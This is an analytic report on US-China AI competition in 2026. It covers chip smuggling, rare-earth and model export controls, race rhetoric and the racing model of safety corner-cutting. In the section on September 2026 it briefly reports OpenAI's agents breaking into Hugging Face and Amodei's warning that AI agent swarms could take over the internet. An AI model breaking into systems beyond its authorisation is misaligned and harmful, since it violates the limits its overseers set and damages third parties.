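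### Did recent Chinese models use Blackwell chips?

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. According to ChinaTalk, his analysis found the "fingerprint" of Blackwell chips in six leading models. Nine months earlier, a senior American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its then-upcoming model on Blackwells, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

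The claim is plausible. Epoch AI thinks that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, and the indictment in the Supermicro case describes shipments of them. But the official was anonymous, and DePue's finding is one person's inference. Technical traces in a model can suggest which chips its developer wrote software for, but the developer may have written that software for customers who own Blackwells. Purchase records or logs from the training run would be much stronger evidence.

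Even if DePue is right, the developers may not have broken any rules. Before November, a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwells in Malaysia, though BIS now claims that some of those arrangements were already illegal. The accusation is more serious for DeepSeek if it still does most of its training inside China, because the chips would then probably have been smuggled. The claim doesn't contradict DeepSeek's work with Huawei, since the company could have trained V4 on Blackwells and run it on Huawei's chips.

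### Beijing turned Nvidia away too

China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's own doing. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips and publicly questioned their security. 聯合新聞網, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor. Authorities also reportedly told publicly funded data centres to get more than half their chips from domestic suppliers.

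Nvidia also struggled to sell the H200 in China. In May 2026 American officials approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according to the news site Forkast. Nvidia later gave up on selling the chip in China. Yet Alibaba and ByteDance had asked for more than a million H200s for data centres abroad. Beijing may have been content with this, since chips in Malaysia help Chinese developers without taking customers from Huawei at home.

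Beijing's refusal of American chips weakens Jensen Huang's argument that selling them would keep China dependent. Beijing was willing to make its best companies wait to protect Huawei, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* finds no sign that the offer of H200s changed its plans. The refusal also complicates the case for the controls, because supporters cannot attribute China's lack of those chips to Washington. Still, Beijing might have been less suspicious if Washington had never cut off supplies.

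### How much did the controls add?

China wanted its own chips long before the US chip controls of October 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and the following year its Made in China 2025 plan set a target of making 70 per cent of core components and materials at home by 2025. Huawei launched an Ascend chip for training AI in 2019. In July 2022, the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making 7-nanometre-class chips. American pressure also began before the controls. Washington had restricted Huawei since 2019 and had persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

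The controls mainly changed who wanted Chinese chips. Before them, the state paid for factories while Alibaba and Tencent bought from Nvidia. Chinese companies still imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between the H20's launch in 2024 and the restrictions of April 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They turned to Huawei in large numbers only after Washington had restricted even the H20 and Beijing had discouraged them from returning to Nvidia. Both governments therefore created Huawei's protected market, and the early controls, which let weaker Nvidia chips through, had less effect than either side tends to assume.

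The controls have sped up China's efforts to become self-reliant more than its actual progress. Huawei still needs foreign memory, and Chinese companies that design their own chips often still have them made abroad. After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, the Financial Times reported. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply. There is better evidence that the controls have reduced China's computing power, since its companies have paid smugglers, moved training abroad and asked for chips they did not get. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because Beijing's own refusals and Chinese companies' smaller budgets would have kept China's total below America's anyway.

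### What would settle it

The November rule is an unusually good test of chip controls because it affects some Chinese developers more than others. Paul Triolo, now at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on data centres abroad. If their big releases slip in 2027 while those of developers with chips at home stay on schedule, the difference would be a fair measure of how much losing rented chips slows developers. The American crackdown on distillation will complicate the comparison, since it also affects Moonshot. Kyle Chan expects that crackdown to slow smaller updates first and the loss of computing power to delay the large flagship models, which may help to separate the two effects. The comparison also depends on BIS enforcing the rule.

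DeepSeek's V5 is the best early test of self-reliance. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Ascend 950s and it stays about as close to the frontier as V4 did, Chinese chips will have become a real substitute. Engineers who take apart the new Ascends can look for evidence of who made the memory. Outsiders will still need to know which chips other models were trained on, but more than 40 per cent of the models in a Hugging Face analysis had no usable indication of their training hardware.

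The hardest question to answer is whether Chinese companies would stay with Huawei if they could buy Nvidia's best chips again. Both governments would have to allow those purchases, and at the end of 2026 neither seems likely to.

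## China's own export controls, and limits on each other's models

Chinese regulators steered companies away from Nvidia's chips mostly through private advice, but China's export controls are formal rules. Its controls on minerals helped make Washington back down in the trade war of 2025. In October 2026 China proposed requiring licenses to export its best AI models as well. By then Washington had briefly barred foreigners from using two American models and had ordered US civilian agencies to remove a Chinese one.

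### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Rare earths are 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. Chips contain little of them, but chipmaking machines depend on them. Neodymium magnets drive the motors that position silicon wafers in a lithography machine. Yttrium oxide protects the chambers where plasma etches circuits, and factories polish wafers with cerium oxide. China mines nearly 70 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes almost 90 per cent, according to News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit*. Chipmakers also need gallium, which is not a rare earth. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to US government estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

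Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for Biden's latest chip controls. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, and China promised to ease its curbs. Star Tribune's *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend* reported that BIS warned that week that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law. BIS also warned of possible consequences for using American chips to train or run Chinese models. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a Chinese trade specialist took this as a sign that Washington wanted to restrict the whole business around Chinese AI as well as Huawei's supplies.

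A bigger clash followed the Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025, which extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. China's Commerce Ministry called the rule "extremely malicious" (Liu, *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*, 2025). Ten days later the ministry announced controls on more rare earths, battery technology and very hard industrial materials. Its spokesman presented them partly as a response to the American rule (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

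The October controls also reached outside China. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods is 25 per cent. The ministry planned closer checks on licence applications involving advanced chips or AI with military potential. On the same day it blacklisted TechInsights, the firm that had reported on SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, according to Geopolitechs (2025).

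Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and each side agreed to suspend its newest rules for a year. China's April licence requirements stayed in place (Semafor, *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve*, 2025). The White House said China would issue general licences for American users, which it regarded as effectively removing those requirements (Hindustan Times, *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*, 2025). But as long as exports need a licence, Beijing can delay or withhold supplies.

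Rare-earth supply is still uncertain in late 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that American officials complain of rare-earth magnets arriving more slowly and in smaller quantities than they expected, and that Scott Bessent raised this with He Lifeng in November. New sources outside China will take years to develop. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November Beijing extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls, but only until 10 January 2027.

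### What the draft catalogue covers

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export dates from 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technology at all and need a licence to export restricted technology. The catalogue generally covers know-how, not finished products, so a company may sell solar panels abroad even if it may not sell the method of making them. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, when Trump was threatening to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. In July 2025 it added battery manufacturing technology. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that technology.

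On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 more entries, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes how the ministries would treat some of the AI entries:

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data | Prohibited |
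| AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| Core technology of other important large models | Restricted |
| Designs for advanced AI chips and 3D flash memory | Restricted |
| AI information processing and voiceprint recognition | Restricted |

The chip entry covers designs for production at 14 nanometres or finer, and designs that combine several chips in one package, either side by side or stacked. Other entries cover computing clusters, AI that writes malicious code or finds software flaws, and tools for detecting AI-generated content. The list also includes minority languages, which ChinaTalk found surprising.

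For the restricted models, "core technology" includes the weights, important saved versions from training, source code, design details and methods of making training or use more efficient. By ChinaTalk's reading, a model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, safety, training efficiency or number of uses.

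The first test currently covers no models, because the largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second already covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, and such models can meet the second test with far less training compute than the first requires. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses only 95 billion at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as Meituan reported for LongCat 2.0. A developer could avoid the second test by keeping a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

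The ranking test is the vaguest. The ministries name no ranking body, and a cheap, mediocre model could qualify simply because many people use it. A model can also drop out of the top ten without changing, as Kimi K3 nearly did on one index by September.

It is also unclear whether a model's training data matters. The Straits Times reported that the size test applies to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If training on such data is a condition, a developer that used only public web pages could argue that its large model is exempt. But if size alone is enough, several of China's best-known models are already covered.

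### What counts as an export

Letting foreigners use a Chinese model over the internet would not count as an export, but installing a covered model abroad would. The Commerce Ministry excluded APIs, apps, websites and small models that run on a user's own device, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A Malaysian bank could therefore query a restricted Alibaba model without anyone needing a licence, but Alibaba would need one to install an unpublished model on the bank's own servers. Alibaba could qualify for an automatic licence if it ran that model in its own Malaysian data centre.

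Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, would be exempt. The exemption does not settle whether a developer could publish a new model that passes one of the tests. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, and a spokesperson said such exports could proceed once the exporter had registered them, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Moonshot could probably still publish its next model, but the government would know beforehand, and officials could later stop making the licences automatic. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rule appears.

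The ministries began collecting information before that rule. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of ownership, foreign licences and changes that put a listed technology under foreign control, including deals already in progress. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions. The clause on foreign control would cover cases like Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review, and under the new catalogue it could require an export licence for a similar sale.

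The proposal is milder than the restrictions officials discussed in the summer. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The API exemption preserves most of that access, and therefore the developers' foreign sales.

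Comments closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no public sign of a final catalogue. That isn't surprising, since the ministries took about six months to finish the 2025 battery revision and nearly a year for the one before it. The registration requirement continues until the final version takes effect.

Beijing acted faster on robots, announcing on 30 November that exporters would need licences for certain legged robots and related technology from 29 December. The Commerce Ministry said the robots could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). China accounted for 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called the controls a "tit-for-tat" response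 to limits the United States introduced in July on foreign-made robots.

### American limits on models

The United States has restricted some of its own models more severely than the Chinese draft would. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 at all. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities listed the ban in its 22 June issue and the order's withdrawal in its 6 July issue, so the ban probably lasted less than a month.

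The order was soon withdrawn, which weakens the claim by Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360, that it proved America wanted a monopoly. But the withdrawal did little to help Chinese users, because Anthropic already bars them from its services. Washington also formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, a month after Beijing proposed its own licences for them.

Washington has been more consistent about keeping a Chinese model out of government. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published a late-July order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and buy no more of them. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The order extends a December 2025 order for the intelligence agencies, and government suppliers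 must also keep DeepSeek out of their systems, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

The department mainly argues that what officials type into DeepSeek's chatbot may go to servers in China, where the authorities could lawfully obtain it and learn about American staff and programmes. This is a good reason to ban the app, but a weaker one to ban a downloaded copy of the model, which need not send anything to China. The department alleges "multiple threat vectors", so it may also fear hidden flaws that are hard to find by inspecting a model's weights. A complete ban is also easier to enforce than a rule that depends on how each supplier has installed the model.

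The order names only DeepSeek, but Steptoe expects it to discourage American companies from using other Chinese open-weight models as well. In July, Bessent had made a much broader threat, saying that blocking sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers remained possible as a deterrent to distillation. Such sanctions freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. They would hurt developers that sell services in the United States, such as Z.AI, whose models are available through Amazon's cloud.

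Sanctions would have less effect on weights that Americans have already downloaded. The main sanctions statute also exempts "informational materials", which judges cited in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify. American start-ups that use the free models would have to pay for alternatives, while their foreign competitors could keep using them. Washington has so far not taken this step. In October it sanctioned Linwei Ding's start-up and four connected organisations over stolen Google secrets, but none of them is a leading model developer.

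### Similar reasons, and two explanations for them

Both governments cite national security to justify these limits, but China rejects the American justification. After the DeepSeek order, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Four days earlier, the ministry had defended its own draft catalogue by warning that terrorists or other malicious groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. American officials gave similar reasons for reviewing Mythos. The ministry also said that its controls would help keep AI under human control and were not aimed at any country, whereas the American rules name the countries they restrict.

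When Biden proposed controls on exports of model weights in January 2025, the ministry called them a misuse of export controls and a violation of trade rules, according to SHINE's *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports*. Twenty-one months later, the ministry proposed its own licences for model weights.

One explanation is that Beijing is copying American rules. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same as in Biden's 2023 order and his Diffusion Rule, and it seems borrowed, since no known Chinese model reaches it. The ministry said it referred to "internationally accepted practices", according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. The rare-earth controls of 2025 are stronger evidence. Like American rules, they covered goods made abroad with Chinese technology and extended restrictions on listed companies to firms at least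 half owned by them. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the foreign-product provisions are "highly similar" to American ones, and most observers see a deliberate effort to mirror them.

The other explanation is that Beijing has its own security worries. China was restricting technology exports in 2001, and it added algorithms to the list two years before the American chip controls. The prohibited entries depend on how sensitive a model's data is to the Chinese state, a test that the American rules on models do not use. The entries on minority languages and tools for detecting AI-generated content also have no obvious American precedent. Officials were also worried about what models like Mythos could do when they held talks with developers in July, only three months after it appeared.

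The API exemption is consistent with the security explanation because, although a hacker can misuse a model without having its weights, a company that offers only an API keeps control over who uses the model. The promise of automatic licences for open-source models is harder to reconcile with that explanation, since publishing weights gives them to everyone. If fear of hackers were the main motive, Beijing would presumably be stricter about releasing weights. It seems at least as concerned to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue would help to stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security, so Chinese officials may not see the two motives as separate.

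China therefore copied some of the legal methods and the 10²⁶ figure from the United States, but what it chose to protect reflects its own concerns more than imitation. The American example has probably made the controls easier to defend abroad, but China would have had reasons to adopt similar ones without it.

### The answer to the November chip rule

On 17 November, within a day of the American rule on remote access to chips, the Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing had carried out such threats earlier in the year. In June it put export controls on ten American companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*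 (2026). On 5 August it tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin.

This time Beijing made a concession. On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months, although it could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire on 27 November. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. By early December Beijing had announced no measure in response to the chip rule. The robot controls came two weeks after the rule, but the American limits on robots are a more likely cause.

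*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, in The Straits Times, gives several explanations for this restraint. Zhou Mi, a Commerce Ministry researcher, said China was being patient while American agencies with "different practices" decided what they wanted, but added, "We do have many options." Xi also wants stable relations with Washington before a Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thought Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce and could escalate if Washington added more restrictions. How much harm the rule will do is also still unknown, because it depends on how strictly BIS enforces it.

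China's suspension of its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, and its suspension of the gallium ban ends on 27 January. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get an American licence, so Beijing may have to decide whether to extend the suspensions before it knows whether those data centres will get one.

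## Does talk of a race change what governments do?

Each government defends its limits on chips, minerals and models as a response to something the other did first, and American politicians usually call the contest a race. People who use or attack that word make three claims, often without separating them, and all three could be true at once. One is that the two countries are in fact racing. Another is that race talk makes governments compete harder than they otherwise would. The third is that companies and politicians in Washington invoke China to win money or defeat regulation at home.

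If talk of a race describes a real contest, we would expect both governments to make sacrifices in response to each other's actions, including some they don't publicize. If the talk causes the contest, governments should sometimes change course after a speech or a document even though the rival's chips and models have not changed. If the talk is mainly for domestic use, speakers should ask for what they already wanted, and different speakers should draw opposite policies from the same race. In any single case, it helps to ask whether the government or company would have done the same thing without the rival.

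### The security dilemma

The idea that fear alone can produce a contest is old in international relations. The political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms only because it feels unsafe makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and everyone ends up with more weapons and no more security. This can happen even if nobody wants a war, as long as each state is unsure what the others will do with their weapons.

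Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell offensive tools from defensive ones. AI meets at least the second condition. American users of Anthropic's Mythos, for instance, saw it as a defensive tool, while Chinese officials saw it as a possible weapon. Chip controls work similarly, because China responds by building up its own chip industry, which American officials then take as further evidence of a bid for supremacy.

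The security dilemma explains less if one side wants to dominate rather than just be safe, because the other side is then right to be afraid. The American AI Action Plan calls for "dominance" and China's 2017 plan calls for world leadership by 2030, so each government can cite the other's documents to justify its fears.

### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related worry mathematically. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so a less able team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

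A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In a Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to stay behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

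s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The second team's expected payoff is 0.3 whether or not it overtakes, so it has no reason to take more risk. If the gap narrows to 0.1 with enmity unchanged, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. If the gap stays at 0.3 and enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

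Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. By the paper's formulas, if two teams have full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither knows any capability, even its own, because both choose complete safety. The chance is about 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks. It rises to about 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

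Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if capability matters little and enmity is low. For example, with capabilities between 0 and 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with full knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge.

CAISI's published estimates of how far Chinese models trail are information of this kind. By the model's logic, they could encourage American developers to hurry when the gap looks small. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach any agreement.

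The formula also shows what people disagree about in chip controls. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward, which is an argument for widening the gap. Critics reply that the controls also raise enmity. If they widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Nobody knows how to measure the gap or enmity for real governments, so the formula can't be used to settle the disagreement.

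The race model has other limits. In the model, the race happens once, the first AI settles it, and every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice they may also help it, since customers may avoid an AI that misbehaves. Each team's capability is fixed, so none can buy more chips, copy a rival's AI or cut off a rival's supplies, and no government inspects them. A "team" is also much more like OpenAI than the United States, since Trump does not decide how carefully each company tests its AI.

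### Is the race partly a fiction?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But it treated both the race narrative and an actual race as sources of risk, including the risk that developers would cut corners.

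In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further. He called the idea of a race to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody could ever challenge, a "dangerous fiction" that might fulfil itself, as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article's writer is his co-author on a related paper, so the two are not independent witnesses. Most of its evidence concerns American lobbying:

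- In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.
- Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software and data services to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for more Pentagon spending on AI and won large contracts.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition could leave the country behind Chinese competitors.

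The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Lobbying may have contributed, but so could the release of ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which both happened in 2022.

Better evidence that talk of a race serves domestic purposes is that people use it to support opposite policies. Biden's officials and Anthropic have cited the race to argue for restricting chip sales, while David Sacks and Nvidia have cited it to argue for promoting them. Accepting that there is a race therefore doesn't settle which policy to choose.

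Those who think the rivalry is more than talk usually cite what the two governments have done. Washington has given up chip sales worth billions, and Beijing has made its best companies wait for chips so that Huawei can grow. Governments seldom accept such losses for the sake of rhetoric. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, even Graylin, who thinks Washington's race narrative is incomplete, grants that the competition is real.

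These actions are good evidence of an economic and military rivalry, but they don't show that either country can win it for good. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, as other countries followed America to the atomic bomb. On that view, the two countries can compete over AI's future, but it doesn't make sense to talk about winning a race. If coming first did bring a permanent advantage, the contest would also be more dangerous, because the side about to lose would have a reason to sabotage the leader.

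There is less evidence that talk by itself has changed what governments do, though there is some. Transformer dates American fear of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan. That plan alarmed Washington well before Chinese companies had a model to match the best American ones, and by 2021 a national commission was citing China's plans to argue for tighter controls on chipmaking tools. American talk may have affected China too. Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark came shortly before Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, but Beijing had other reasons, and the remark may only have affected the timing. A participant at a Shanghai meeting in 2025 complained that the Action Plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

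### Race language in the two countries' texts

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments used international competition to present AI as inevitable and urgent, so this argument for action is not unique to the United States. They imagined quite different futures for AI, however. The comparison covers strategies from before ChatGPT, and it cannot show whether the language changed any government's policy.

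OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to Transformer. The plan's own recommendations name China in only three contexts. At least in these two documents, a company seeking favourable policies invoked China more freely than the government did. Counting words works poorly across languages, however. Chinese officials tend to complain of containment, hegemony and monopoly, so a search for the word "race" would make them look less preoccupied with the United States than they are.

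### State laws

The argument that regulation would help China has been most useful to American companies in opposing state laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. A year later he signed a narrower safety law. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said a "patchwork" of state laws would help China surge ahead. Trump's December 2025 order against such laws also says the country is in a race with adversaries.

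American technology companies complained about a patchwork of state AI laws, but they had the same complaint about state privacy laws, where China hardly mattered. They would almost certainly have opposed state AI laws even without a Chinese rival, because the laws expose them to costs and lawsuits. China probably made it easier for them to find allies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

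The argument also holds only if the rules would make America lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, and treats this as a lead of one to two years. Testers in 2026 found that China lagged by closer to six months, so that conversion seems to overstate the lead. Even so, a testing rule that delayed a release by two weeks would use up less than a tenth of a six-month lead.

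### Trump on guardrails

Trump made the argument himself in an interview broadcast on 8 November 2026, days after the Republicans lost both houses of Congress (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). He said he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept rules that put America in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He also wrongly claimed that China had no guardrails. Chinese companies must have public chatbots assessed and registered, though China's guidance on losing control of AI is voluntary.

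His other remarks suggest that he would have resisted strict rules even without China, because he thinks the danger is small. He said China was a year behind and the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claimed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). In September he had told Jensen Huang by telephone, in front of a conference audience, that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

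Talk of a race has not stopped Trump from acting on AI safeguards. He ordered voluntary reviews of frontier models in June and signed an accord on outside audits in September, while repeating that America had to beat China. In November, just after Democrats won Congress, he said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. Alarming models and a lost election seem to have influenced him more than any change in what China was doing. Lautier is more skeptical, arguing in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet.

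### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that promise for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over competitors. This is much like the behavior of the leader in the racing model, whose precautions depend on how far ahead it is.

However, Anthropic's nearest competitors are American. It is roughly level with OpenAI and Google and half a year ahead of the best Chinese developers, so if it paused, it would lose its place to the American companies first. Anthropic would therefore probably have changed its policy even without China. But competition with China gives it a public-spirited reason to stay ahead, which commercial rivalry with OpenAI would not. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies "must lead" in developing and deploying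 AI.

### The refusals of September 2026

Calls for a slower pace grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 12 September Amodei published a long essay arguing for a slowdown. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. Amodei's plan started with companies and democracies, but he wrote that slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation. He also wanted to keep the best chips and chipmaking tools from China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

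Trump answered the next day that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He kept to this position abroad, saying at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

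Beijing objected mainly to the part about China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The ministry wanted countries to promote AI in an open and inclusive way, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. None of these responses directly addressed whether China would slow down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, from Beijing's perspective, what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while withholding computing power.

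Trump probably would not have agreed to a slowdown even without China as a rival, since he also thought the danger exaggerated and supported the data centres. Beijing's position is harder to judge. Its plans depend on spreading AI through an economy that needs growth, which is a reason to refuse any slowdown. But Amodei asked China to cooperate in the same essay where he asked America to keep China behind, so Chinese officials could reject the whole proposal without discussing its merits. An offer without the chip restrictions would have been a better test of what they want.

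On the morning of Xi's visit for the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If Trump was right about Xi, each government had its own reasons to keep developing advanced AI and could also cite the other's refusal to slow down.

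## What the two governments have agreed on AI risk

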